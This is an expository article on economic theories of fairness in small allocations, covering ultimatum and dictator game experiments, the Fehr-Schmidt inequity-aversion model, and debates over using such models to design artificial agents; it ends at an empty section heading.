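# Economic theories of fairness in small allocations and their use in designing artificial agents

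## What a small-scale allocation is and what a theory of fairness says about it

The economics of fair division is the study of how people share out money, goods or burdens, which divisions they accept as fair, and which rules for dividing they can defend. Economists run laboratory experiments in which a few people divide real money, and they also prove what properties different division rules have. Computer scientists have since drawn on both kinds of work, mostly to build software agents that bargain with people or distribute resources among them.

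Different principles of fairness can divide the same sum differently. Suppose a manager has a bonus of 600 dollars for two workers who finished a job together. Mara worked 30 hours and Joel worked 10. An equal split gives each of them 300 dollars. A split by contribution, measured in hours, gives Mara 450 and Joel 150. A split by need could favor Joel, who owes 400 dollars for urgent dental treatment when Mara has no such expense. If the manager covers that bill first and halves the remaining 200, Joel gets 500 and Mara gets 100. The split by contribution also depends on how contribution is measured. If Joel works twice as fast as Mara and the manager counts finished pieces instead of hours, Mara gets 360 and Joel gets 240.

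### Fairness in the small

A small-scale allocation is the division of a limited good or burden among a few identifiable people. For example, a manager might divide a fixed sum between two workers whom the manager knows by name. Such allocations are usually contrasted with the distribution of income in a whole society, where a government deals with millions of people by category and the rules affect how much there is to distribute.

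Jon Elster's *Local Justice* helped establish small-scale allocation as a subject of its own. It studied how particular institutions choose students for college, patients for organ transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. In a 1993 review of the book, the economist Alvin Roth describes the three kinds of task that Elster distinguishes. In selection, an institution ranks people and hands out the good from the top until it runs out. In admission, it compares each person with a threshold and gives the good to everyone who passes. In placement, it matches people to units that differ from one another, such as places at different schools. The criteria vary too. Honours may go by merit, intensive-care beds by need, and layoffs in unionised firms by seniority. According to Roth, Elster found no concise set of organising principles in this material and readily said so. Most of these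 goods are also indivisible. A hospital has to rank its patients because it cannot divide a kidney among them, whereas a manager can divide a bonus among employees.

H. Peyton Young's *Equity* (1994) takes a more formal approach. It works through seven everyday problems, including the order in which the US Army released its soldiers after the Second World War, the allocation of kidneys, and the division of inheritances. Young argues that equity cannot be reduced to one formula and that in practice people balance need, desert and social utility. In a review of *Equity*, Robert Kuenne points out a limit that Young accepts at the outset, which is that he takes the claimants' demands as valid without examining what makes them valid. In the bonus case, this means assuming that Mara and Joel are both entitled to something and working out how much. Deciding whether the firm's owners should have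 kept the 600 dollars would require another kind of theory.

Those other theories give surprisingly little help with the bonus. Utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total welfare in it, probably favours Joel, because 400 dollars does more good for someone with an unpaid bill. John Rawls wrote the principles of *A Theory of Justice* for the basic institutions of a society, and a single firm's bonus is not one of them. Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if it came about through just acquisition and voluntary transfer, which leaves the manager free to do whatever the contract permits. Elster compares local practice with all three. Young goes further and concludes that none of the major theories explains how societies settle distributive problems in practice. (That is a complaint about their power to explain. A utilitarian can reply that societies often settle these problems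 badly.)

Neither author considers only small groups. Young's cases include the tax burden and the apportionment of legislative seats, and a wartime draft affects a large part of a population. In the laboratory, economists reproduce the narrower case, with a handful of recipients whom the divider can single out.

### A description, a rule and a procedure

Someone who calls 300 dollars each "the fair split" could mean that most people would choose it, that it follows from a rule with some attractive property, or that Mara and Joel arrived at it by a process they had both agreed to. Different evidence would settle each of these claims, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

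A description of behaviour is tested by observation. If an economist claims that people usually divide a windfall about equally, we can check by giving people windfalls and observing how they divide them.

A rule is a function that takes the total and some facts about the people and returns a share for each. Economists establish a rule's properties by mathematical proof. *Equity and Economic Theory* (Kranich, 1995) introduces this analysis of fairness and considers how far it could help with real allocation problems. One property a rule can have is that nobody gains by claiming under two names. Suppose Mara enters her 30 hours on the timesheet under two names, with 15 hours each. Under an equal split, three names now share the 600 dollars, and Mara collects 400 instead of 300. Under a split in proportion to hours, she collects 225 twice, which is the 450 she would have had anyway. Of the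 two rules, only the proportional one has this property. No survey could overturn that result, but it remains open how much weight the property deserves in an office where the manager knows everybody.

A procedure is a sequence of steps that ends in a division, such as a lottery, a queue, or a round of haggling. Its results depend on how people behave while it runs, and their behavior can defeat its purpose. Roth describes how the American system for allocating organs gave patients points partly on medical grounds, such as tissue type, and partly for time on the waiting list. Doctors then began to list unborn fetuses so that they would build up waiting time before birth. Waiting time roughly indicates need for most patients, because a long wait usually goes with a worsening condition. This doesn't hold for many fetuses, whose organ defects begin to do harm only after separation from the mother's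 circulation. The doctors were acting for their patients and within the rules, and officials had to revise the rules.

In the model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that made the term standard, "inequity aversion" means a dislike of payoff differences, not of undeserved outcomes. *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) gives the function, whose only inputs are what each person receives and two weights, one for having less than others and one for having more. It does not account for hours, needs or promises. If Mara receives 450 dollars and Joel 150, each earns 15 dollars an hour, yet the function reduces both their utilities because their payoffs are 300 dollars apart. If each receives 300 dollars, the function subtracts nothing, although Joel now earns 30 dollars an hour and Mara 10. An equity rule, which gives each person an outcome in proportion to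 a relevant input such as work or investment, would rank the first division above the second. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note experiments that the function fits poorly, including some in which people gave less to a partner they knew to be richer.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Most of the experimental evidence comes from two simple games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares; if not, neither gets anything. The players know these rules beforehand, play once, and usually cannot talk to each other. In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other cannot reject it.

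The standard prediction assumes that each player cares only about their own money and knows that the other does too. In this example, the sum is 10 dollars, divisible into whole dollars, and the offer is *s*. Game theorists derive the prediction by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back.

1. The responder compares *s* dollars from accepting with 0 from rejecting. For any offer of 1 dollar or more, accepting is better.
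2. At an offer of 0 the responder gets nothing either way, so self-interest does not settle the choice.
3. The proposer foresees this. Any offer of 1 dollar or more will succeed and will leave the proposer 10 − *s* dollars. Among those offers the best is *s* = 1, which leaves 9.
4. If the responder would accept 0 as well, the proposer offers 0 and keeps all 10. Otherwise the proposer offers 1.

The prediction is therefore that the proposer keeps either everything or everything except the smallest unit. These two outcomes are almost the same when the smallest unit is a cent rather than a dollar. If the sum is perfectly divisible, the only predicted offer is 0, because the proposer could always gain by slightly reducing a positive offer.

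The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, so De Jong and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they call the smallest positive offer the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is any pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject everything below 5 dollars, and the proposer offers 5. A lower offer would bring the proposer nothing and a higher one would bring less than 5, while the responder can do no better than accept. An even split is therefore also an equilibrium. Backward induction rules out the responder's threat, because rejecting an offer of 3 dollars would mean losing 3 dollars, and a purely self-interested person would not do that. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if, at every point in the game, neither player could gain by abandoning their strategy alone.

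A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game will make a generous offer if they expect a low one to be rejected, so a generous offer does not refute self-interest. A responder who turns down 3 dollars is much harder to explain by self-interest.

In the dictator game, the player keeps 10 − *s* whatever anyone else thinks, so a self-interested player sets *s* = 0. Because the dictator doesn't have to guess how another person will react, economists compare this game with the ultimatum game to estimate the effect of the power to reject, which is roughly the amount proposers give beyond what dictators give. People depart from the self-interested prediction in both games, and ultimatum offers average about 40 per cent of the sum in the experiments that de Jong and colleagues cite.

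The basic games leave out nearly everything that made the bonus hard to divide. Neither player has worked for the money, and neither knows what the other needs. Equality is therefore more or less the default benchmark, and estimates from these games apply primarily to windfalls.

### From describing people to directing agents

A descriptive model describes how people behave and is judged by whether it predicts what they do, while a prescriptive model specifies how an agent should behave. De Jong and colleagues propose basing a prescriptive model on a descriptive model of human fairness, for use in systems that bargain for people, distribute resources or schedule the de-icing of aircraft. A designer who assumes that everyone is purely self-interested will build an agent that offers 1 dollar out of 10, which human responders will often reject, leaving the agent with nothing.

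This is sound advice for getting offers accepted, because the designer has a goal and the description of human behaviour supplies the means. It does not establish that the resulting offers are right. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that no valid argument leads from factual premises alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is a fact about people, while "Lying is unethical" is a moral claim. A designer could make such an argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to share human values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that this works formally, but ask what justifies the premise. Their objection has force in small allocations. Suppose managers regularly give women smaller bonuses than men for the same hours. A model fitted to those managers' decisions would predict them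 well, but an agent that followed it would discriminate against women too.

This dispute belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents act in morally acceptable ways by their own decision procedure. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, sorted the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down strategy, programmers write a moral theory or a set of rules into the system, which uses it to rank its options. In a bottom-up strategy, the system acquires its behaviour from cases, by learning or by simulated evolution. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that an action has too many consequences to compute. They also point out that learning does not reliably turn children into moral adults. According to *Learning Machine Morality*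 (2023), the top-down approach was the mainstream one in AI safety until recently, and newer methods infer moral preferences from human behaviour or text. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

A tested, numerical account of fairness looks attractive to designers of artificial agents. Allen and colleagues remark that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification. Dividing 10 dollars between two players comes close to having one, because the options are few, the payoffs are known, and a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's assigns every possible division a number that a program can maximise. A programmer can choose the formula in advance and still estimate its weights from people's choices. Designers could already maximise other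 numbers, such as the average payoff in a group or the payoff of its worst-off member, and De Jong and colleagues want to add a measure supported by experiments on human subjects. It is less clear whether human behaviour sets a high enough standard. Allen and colleagues discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which an agent passes if an interrogator cannot tell its actions from a person's, and they record the worry that resembling people may be too little to require of a machine.

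## How people divide money in ultimatum and dictator games

The German economist Werner Güth and two of his students ran the first ultimatum game experiment at the end of the 1970s. Many earlier experimenters had let people bargain face to face, so looks, acquaintance and trust could affect the deal. Güth wanted to exclude these influences, and he began with the simplest bargaining he could think of, one offer and one answer. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that earlier studies had already shown people dividing rewards fairly when nobody could object. Güth wondered whether the same fairness would appear once the other person could respond.

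Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had 21 proposers divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the average offer in the first session was 37 per cent of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of those 21 offers. Experience moved proposers somewhat towards the self-interested prediction, but they stayed far from it, and some lost everything by offering so little.

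### What the pooled experiments show

Hundreds of experiments followed. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum, and responders refused 16.2 per cent of offers.

The refusal rate looks modest because most proposers avoid offers that responders would refuse. In the 875 games that Falk tabulates, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers near half the sum, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below a fifth.

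These refusals can make a fairly generous offer the most profitable one. Suppose responders accept 4 dollars out of 10 in 95 per cent of games but accept 2 dollars in only 40 per cent. A proposer who offers 4 dollars earns 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 dollars on average, while one who offers 2 earns 8 × 0.40 = 3.20. Using the refusal rates observed in experiments, Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at either about 40 per cent or an even split. The average proposer offers close to this, so a perfectly selfish proposer who knew roughly how people respond would be hard to tell from a fair-minded one.

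Responders' decisions depend more on the share they are offered than on the amount of money. In the regression by Oosterbeek and colleagues, enlarging the sum by 48 per cent reduces refusals about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. If the offer is 3 dollars out of 10, one more percentage point gives the responder another 10 cents. Enlarging the sum to 14.80 dollars at the same 30 per cent share gives the responder another 1.44 dollars, about 14 times as much.

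Refusal rates also depend on the experimenter's procedure. Some studies use what economists call the strategy method, in which responders must say which offers they would accept before they learn the actual offer. Refusal rates are about 13 percentage points higher under this method, perhaps because people set stricter terms when they consider offers in the abstract than when they have a real offer of money in front of them.

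*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), the standard summary of research on the dictator game, covers more than a hundred experiments. Dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. This average describes few of them well, because about 36 per cent gave nothing, about 17 per cent gave half and around 5 per cent gave everything.

### Separating generosity from fear of refusal

Proposers offer 40 per cent on average and dictators give 28, but these averages come from different laboratories with different players and instructions. The gap of about 12 percentage points is therefore only a rough estimate of what responders gain from the power to refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the two games under the same conditions in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*.

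Proposers in ultimatum games offered more than dictators gave in an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which suggests that a taste for fairness is not the only reason proposers offer so much. The experimenters put the two players of each pair in separate rooms, kept them anonymous, and had each person play once for 5 or 10 dollars. In the ultimatum games, by Falk's tally, 82 per cent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the money and nobody offered less than 20 per cent. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that, with 10 dollars to divide, 21 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half, and the most common gift was 3 dollars. Doubling the sum from 5 to 10 dollars made no difference to this result.

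Fairness alone therefore cannot explain ultimatum offers. Fear of refusal alone cannot explain them either, since 79 per cent of those dictators gave something away even though recipients could not refuse. When Forsythe and colleagues asked people to play for hypothetical money, dictators no longer gave less than proposers offered. People said they would be more generous than they were with real money, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask how people would divide a sum.

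In 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick made refusal harmless to the proposer in what they called the impunity game. The proposer chose between an even split of 4 dollars and an uneven one that gave the proposer between 2.20 and 3.80 dollars. A responder who refused an uneven split lost their own share, but the proposer kept theirs. Over the last five rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game with the same options, 30 per cent of pairs ended with an uneven offer that the responder accepted, as backward induction predicts. In the impunity game, all pairs did.

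That result seems inconsistent with the dictators who gave away 3 dollars, so Bolton and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out why the two differed. They concluded that dictators decide how much to give out of the whole session's money rather than out of each game. Players in the impunity experiment had ten games, while the dictators of Forsythe and colleagues had only one. Bolton and colleagues also found that a dictator with several recipients made little effort to treat them equally. They describe dictators as people whose rules about giving limit their self-interest. Such a rule can determine how much to give in total without determining who gets it, so following it is different from wanting each division to be fair.

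### Stakes, earned money and the option to take

Proposers offer only a slightly smaller share when the sums are large. Lisa Cameron tested whether people refuse low offers only because the sums are trivial. She used sums of up to 200,000 rupiah in Indonesia, then about 100 dollars in a country where yearly income per head was about 670 dollars. Falk reports that 57 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the largest sum. In the pooled data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, going from the smallest sum to the largest lowers the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. These experiments provide little evidence about how responders treat low offers when the stakes are high, because proposers with a great deal to lose rarely make them.

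In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth around 40 weeks' wages. To get low offers, they told proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. Refusals became rarer as the sum grew and almost vanished at the top, as one would expect if people weigh the cost of refusing. Turning down a tenth of the largest sum costs about a month's pay, compared with one dollar for a tenth of 10 dollars. Because of the hint, the offers are a poor guide to what people would offer unprompted, but it distorts the comparison of refusals across sums less.

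Where the money comes from has a larger effect on dictators. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some dictators earn 10 or 40 dollars by answering questions from a business-school entrance test, and gave others the money. Fewer than one in five of those given the money kept all of it, compared with 79 per cent of those who earned 10 dollars and 70 per cent of those who earned 40. When the researchers also could not see who gave what, at least 95 per cent of the earners gave nothing.

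The result of this experiment fits self-interest and a sense of desert equally well, because the recipients had done nothing towards earning the sum and an equity rule would also award them nothing. It therefore does not show that people are selfish and give generously in the laboratory only because the money is free. An auction described by Güth and Kocher gives some support to desert. Güth and his colleague Reinhard Tietz sold the roles of proposer and responder to the highest bidders, and the winning proposers paid about twice as much as the winning responders. Hardly anyone then split the sum evenly. The responders received about a third, which matches their share of the total paid for the two roles.

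Dictators give less when their choices are hidden, even if they have not earned the money. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) handed each dictator an envelope of ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper. The dictator privately removed any ten items and dropped the envelope in a box, so all the envelopes held ten items and felt much alike. Two further envelopes contained only paper, so finding no money in an envelope did not prove that a dictator had taken it. Two thirds of the dictators left no money, and fewer than 6 per cent left half. Bolton and colleagues dispute that secrecy caused the drop in giving. They tested directly whether being observed by the experimenter affects giving and found no effect. They suspect that differences between the studies' written instructions explain the drop.

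List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied the choices open to dictators. Both players started with 5 dollars, and the dictator had another 5 to share or keep. Of these dictators, 71 per cent gave something. When List told other dictators that they could also take one dollar from the recipient, 35 per cent gave. When they could take all 5 of the recipient's dollars, 10 per cent gave. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, also found that the option to take reduced giving. Engel had reported no significant effect of the option in his pooled data, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked his coding in 2014 and found that the option reduced giving by a significant and sizeable amount.

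These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that giving reflects a fixed concern for the other person's income. Someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing should still prefer it when a third option that they don't want is added. Yet a larger proportion of List's dictators neither gave nor took when they were allowed to take a dollar than when they weren't. A likely explanation is that people judge a choice by comparing it with the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the ordinary dictator game, but it looks like restraint when taking is possible.

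### Small-scale societies

Most of these players were students in rich countries. Alvin Roth and colleagues compared students in four cities in 1991 and found that after ten rounds the most common offer was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40 per cent in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were also the most willing to accept any given offer up to 60 per cent, which seems to be why proposers there offered less.

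It is harder to say whether such gaps reflect national culture. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan and Nancy Buchan and colleagues found the reverse, even though both teams recruited their American students in Pennsylvania and their Japanese students in Tokyo. In the pooled data, offers did not differ significantly between world regions, but Asian responders refused more often than American ones. Of the national traits Oosterbeek and colleagues tested, only respect for authority was related to offers, which were lower where people respected authority more.

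The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers looked for greater contrasts. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Falk gives figures for these groups among others:

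| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |

The Machiguenga and the Hadza of the small camps offered almost the same share, but the Hadza refused more than a quarter of offers and the Machiguenga refused one, so a low offer was much riskier among the Hadza. Differences within regions also help to explain why Oosterbeek and colleagues saw no regional pattern in offers. Within Tanzania alone, average offers ranged from 27 per cent in the small Hadza camps to 42 per cent among Sangu herders, and this variation is lost in an average for all of Africa.

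Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people relied more on market exchange, and in those where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. Together the two factors accounted for a substantial part of the differences between groups. In a second round of fieldwork, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues measured market integration by the proportion of a household's food that was bought rather than grown, hunted or gathered, and again found higher offers where people bought more.

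The evidence that regular trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers is suggestive at best. Societies that trade a lot differ from others in many ways, and in the first study individual characteristics did not predict how people played, although group characteristics did. If trading itself changed people, we would expect the most active traders in a village to make higher offers than their neighbours.

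Responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea turned down many offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues attribute this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift commits the receiver to repay it whenever the giver chooses and makes the receiver subordinate until then. People there are therefore wary of gifts they did not ask for. Players elsewhere also seem to have treated the game like a familiar situation. The people of Lamalera divide each whale by detailed rules that give many households a share, and their proposers mostly offered half or more.

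### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that how people play these games often does not predict how they behave in ordinary life. They suppose that a person weighs the money an act brings against how wrong it seems, and that the wrongness counts for more when others are watching. A laboratory player knows that a researcher is recording every choice. The sums are usually small, the players have volunteered, and the experimenter has decided which acts are possible. Levitt and List think that most of these features push people towards generosity. They cite the dictators who stopped giving when they could take, and those who gave less when Hoffman's team could not identify them.

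Levitt and List's best evidence from outside the laboratory is List's 2006 study of sports-card dealers. In a laboratory-style game, dealers who received a higher price supplied a better card. List then had buyers make the same kind of offers on the floor of a card show, to dealers who did not know about the study. Dealers from out of town, who had little repeat business to protect, supplied no better cards for the higher price. Local dealers did, which suggests they were protecting their reputation rather than showing gratitude. Levitt and List also cite a field experiment in which Uri Gneezy and List paid student workers 20 dollars an hour instead of the promised 12. The students worked harder for about the first hour and a half, and then the difference disappeared.

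Camerer (2015), in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, replies that most experimenters want to establish general principles about how incentives, rules and information affect behaviour, rather than to reproduce a particular shop or charity in the laboratory. He also argues that tests of whether laboratory results carry over should compare settings in which the people, task and incentives are as similar as possible, and that laboratory and field results agree in most such comparisons. He considers the contrast in List's card data statistically weaker than List's conclusion suggests.

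Camerer cites work by Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008), who knew whether individual Zurich students had given to two university charity funds over several semesters, and then invited some of them to a donation experiment. The correlation between giving in the two settings was between 0.25 and 0.40. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied fishermen at a Brazilian lake and found that those who contributed more to a common pot in an experiment also used nets and traps with larger holes, which preserve the stock by letting young animals escape.

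A correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 means that giving in one setting accounts for only 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in the other. Benz and Meier also found that people were more generous in the experiment than outside it. Their data support Camerer on who gives more than whom, but Levitt and List on how much people give. A dictator game can therefore help a little in predicting which of two people is more likely to share, but the average of 28 per cent is a poor forecast of what anyone will give a stranger on the street.

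Refusals in the ultimatum game stand up to this criticism better than gifts do. When Bolton and Zwick hid the players' choices from the experimenter, the proportion of games that followed the self-interested prediction rose from 30 to 46 per cent. It reached 100 per cent when refusal could not hurt the proposer. The responder's power to punish therefore explains much more of ultimatum play than scrutiny does, though scrutiny may explain part of it.

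### Which motives remain mixed together

The games clearly show that many people will give up money to refuse a division they dislike, and that proposers anticipate this. They are much less informative about people's motives. A proposer who offers 4 dollars out of 10 may care about the responder, follow a rule of near-equal sharing, or only want to keep the other 6 dollars without risking rejection. The dictator game removes the third motive but leaves the first two, along with the wish not to look greedy.

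Selfish-looking results are equally hard to interpret. Prasnikar and Roth (1992) had nine proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the best. The average offer started at $8.90 out of $10 and soon rose to nearly the whole sum, leaving even the winning proposer with almost nothing. A proposer who wanted an even split could not get one, because someone else would outbid a $5 offer. The players may have cared about fairness as much as those in any two-person game, but they could not act on it under these rules.

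Refusals are also ambiguous because they can come from a dislike of inequality or a wish to punish an unkind offer. A responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 removes a gap of 6 dollars between the players and also costs the proposer 8. Economists who fitted utility functions to these results had to choose which motive to include, and other experimenters tried to separate the two by having a computer make the offer.

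Neither motive explains the Papuan refusals well. A responder who turns down 7 dollars out of 10 was offered the larger share and has hardly been treated unkindly. Discomfort at being 4 dollars ahead could explain the refusal, but only if the responder would pay more than 1.75 dollars to remove each dollar of the gap. Henrich's team could offer a better explanation because they knew what accepting a gift commits people to in those villages, which they could not have learned from the game's payoffs.

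## Utility functions that put a price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explained why people refuse low offers by assuming that some will give up money to reduce the gap between their own payoff and someone else's, and that people differ in how much they will give up. They kept the rest of the standard theory, including the assumption that players reason correctly about one another. They wanted to explain the apparent conflict between the fairly even splits people make in an ultimatum game and the very uneven results they accept in competitive markets.

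### The Fehr-Schmidt function

In a group of n people who receive the payoffs x₁ to xₙ, person i has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all the other people j. The first term is the person's own money. The next adds up how far each better-off person is ahead, and alpha (α) is the weight on that total. The last adds up how far person i is ahead of each worse-off person, with the weight beta (β). Taking the maximum of a gap and zero means that each other person enters only one of the sums. Dividing by n − 1 turns the totals into averages, so inequality does not weigh more simply because the group is larger.

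Suppose three people receive 2, 5 and 11 dollars, and the one with 5 dollars has an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3. That person is 6 dollars behind one person and 3 dollars ahead of the other. Their utility is 5 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.15 × 3 = 2.75, so they would be just as content if all three received 2.75 dollars. The 9-dollar gap between the other two does not affect their utility.

Fehr and Schmidt required beta to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than alpha. In a two-person game, someone who is ahead and has a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a beta of 1, they would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, and so have a negative beta, but left them out of the model because such people make almost no difference to the games in the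 paper. Alpha has no upper limit. A person who is behind will pay 1 dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars when alpha is 1 and 1.25 dollars when alpha is 4.

The function takes equal payoffs as the benchmark, which suits laboratory games. Fehr and Schmidt consider it an empirical question whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory. They cite Truman Bewley's finding that workers in firms without a union compare their pay only within the firm.

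### The smallest acceptable offer

The function precisely solves the responder's problem in the ultimatum game. Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be *s* < 1/2.

1. If the responder accepts, the proposer has 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*. The responder's utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*).
2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, there is no gap, and the utility is 0.
3. Accepting is at least as good when *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α.
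4. The smallest acceptable share is therefore α/(1 + 2α).

With 10 units to divide and an alpha of 0.6, the responder needs at least 10 × 0.6/2.2 = 2.73 units to accept. If the units are indivisible, the responder rejects an offer of 2, which gives a utility of 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, and accepts an offer of 3, which gives a utility of 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6.

The threshold rises with alpha but flattens out quickly and never reaches one half. Anyone who refuses 4 units out of 10 but accepts 5 has an alpha above 2, but researchers cannot tell from the refusals whether it is 3 or 30. The average alpha can therefore depend heavily on the values they assign to a few stubborn responders.

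For offers above one half, the responder's utility from accepting is *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is positive for any β below 1. The model therefore cannot account for the Au and Gnau responders who refused more than half.

### What the proposer offers

A proposer who offers *s*, up to one half, and has the offer accepted gets the utility (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*). Each extra dollar offered narrows the gap between the players by 2 dollars, because one loses what the other gains. This is worth 2β to the proposer, which is more than the dollar given up if β is above one half. Such a proposer raises the offer until the shares are equal, but no further, because giving more would cost money and also put the proposer behind.

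With 10 dollars to divide and a beta of 0.6, for example, an even split is worth 5 to the proposer, and offering 3 dollars is worth 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6. With a beta of 0.3, offering 3 dollars is worth 5.8, more than the even split. A proposer with a beta below one half gives only to avoid a refusal. If they knew the responder's alpha, they would offer the smallest amount the responder would accept.

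Usually the proposer doesn't know it and has to judge the odds. Fehr and Schmidt chose a simple distribution that seemed consistent with ultimatum experiments. Alpha is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent, so the thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 4/9 of the sum. Beta is 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent. A proposer who knows these percentages has only five offers worth considering, because anything between two thresholds gives money away without winning over more responders. The average utility of each offer is as follows:

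| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer with beta 0 | Proposer with beta 0.25 | Proposer with beta 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 90% | **0.600** | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.556 | **0.528** | 0.489 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

The selfish proposer offers a third, the mildly inequity-averse one offers 4/9 and the strongly inequity-averse one offers half. A formula in the paper gives the two lower offers as 0.3 and 0.4, apparently by rounding, but responders with an alpha of 1 would refuse 0.3. The mildly inequity-averse proposer, with a beta of 0.25, only slightly prefers offering 4/9 to offering a third, and would offer a third if its beta were below about 0.235.

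The predicted average offer is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 4/9 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 43 per cent of the sum, compared with 40 per cent in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. Seventy per cent of predicted offers lie between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, almost exactly the observed proportion. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because Fehr and Schmidt based their percentages for beta on ultimatum offers.

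The model fits refusals much worse. It predicts a refusal only when a proposer with a beta of 0 meets a responder with an alpha of 4, which happens in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent of games, whereas 16 per cent of games in the pooled experiments ended in refusal. Part of the difference probably comes from the assumption that proposers know how likely each offer is to be refused. Real proposers sometimes guess badly. No proposer in the model offers 30 per cent, but 40 per cent of responders would refuse such an offer. The distribution also has too many responders who accept very low offers. Thirty per cent of all responders accept any positive offer, whereas Güth and Kocher found that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below a fifth.

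### The same numbers in other games

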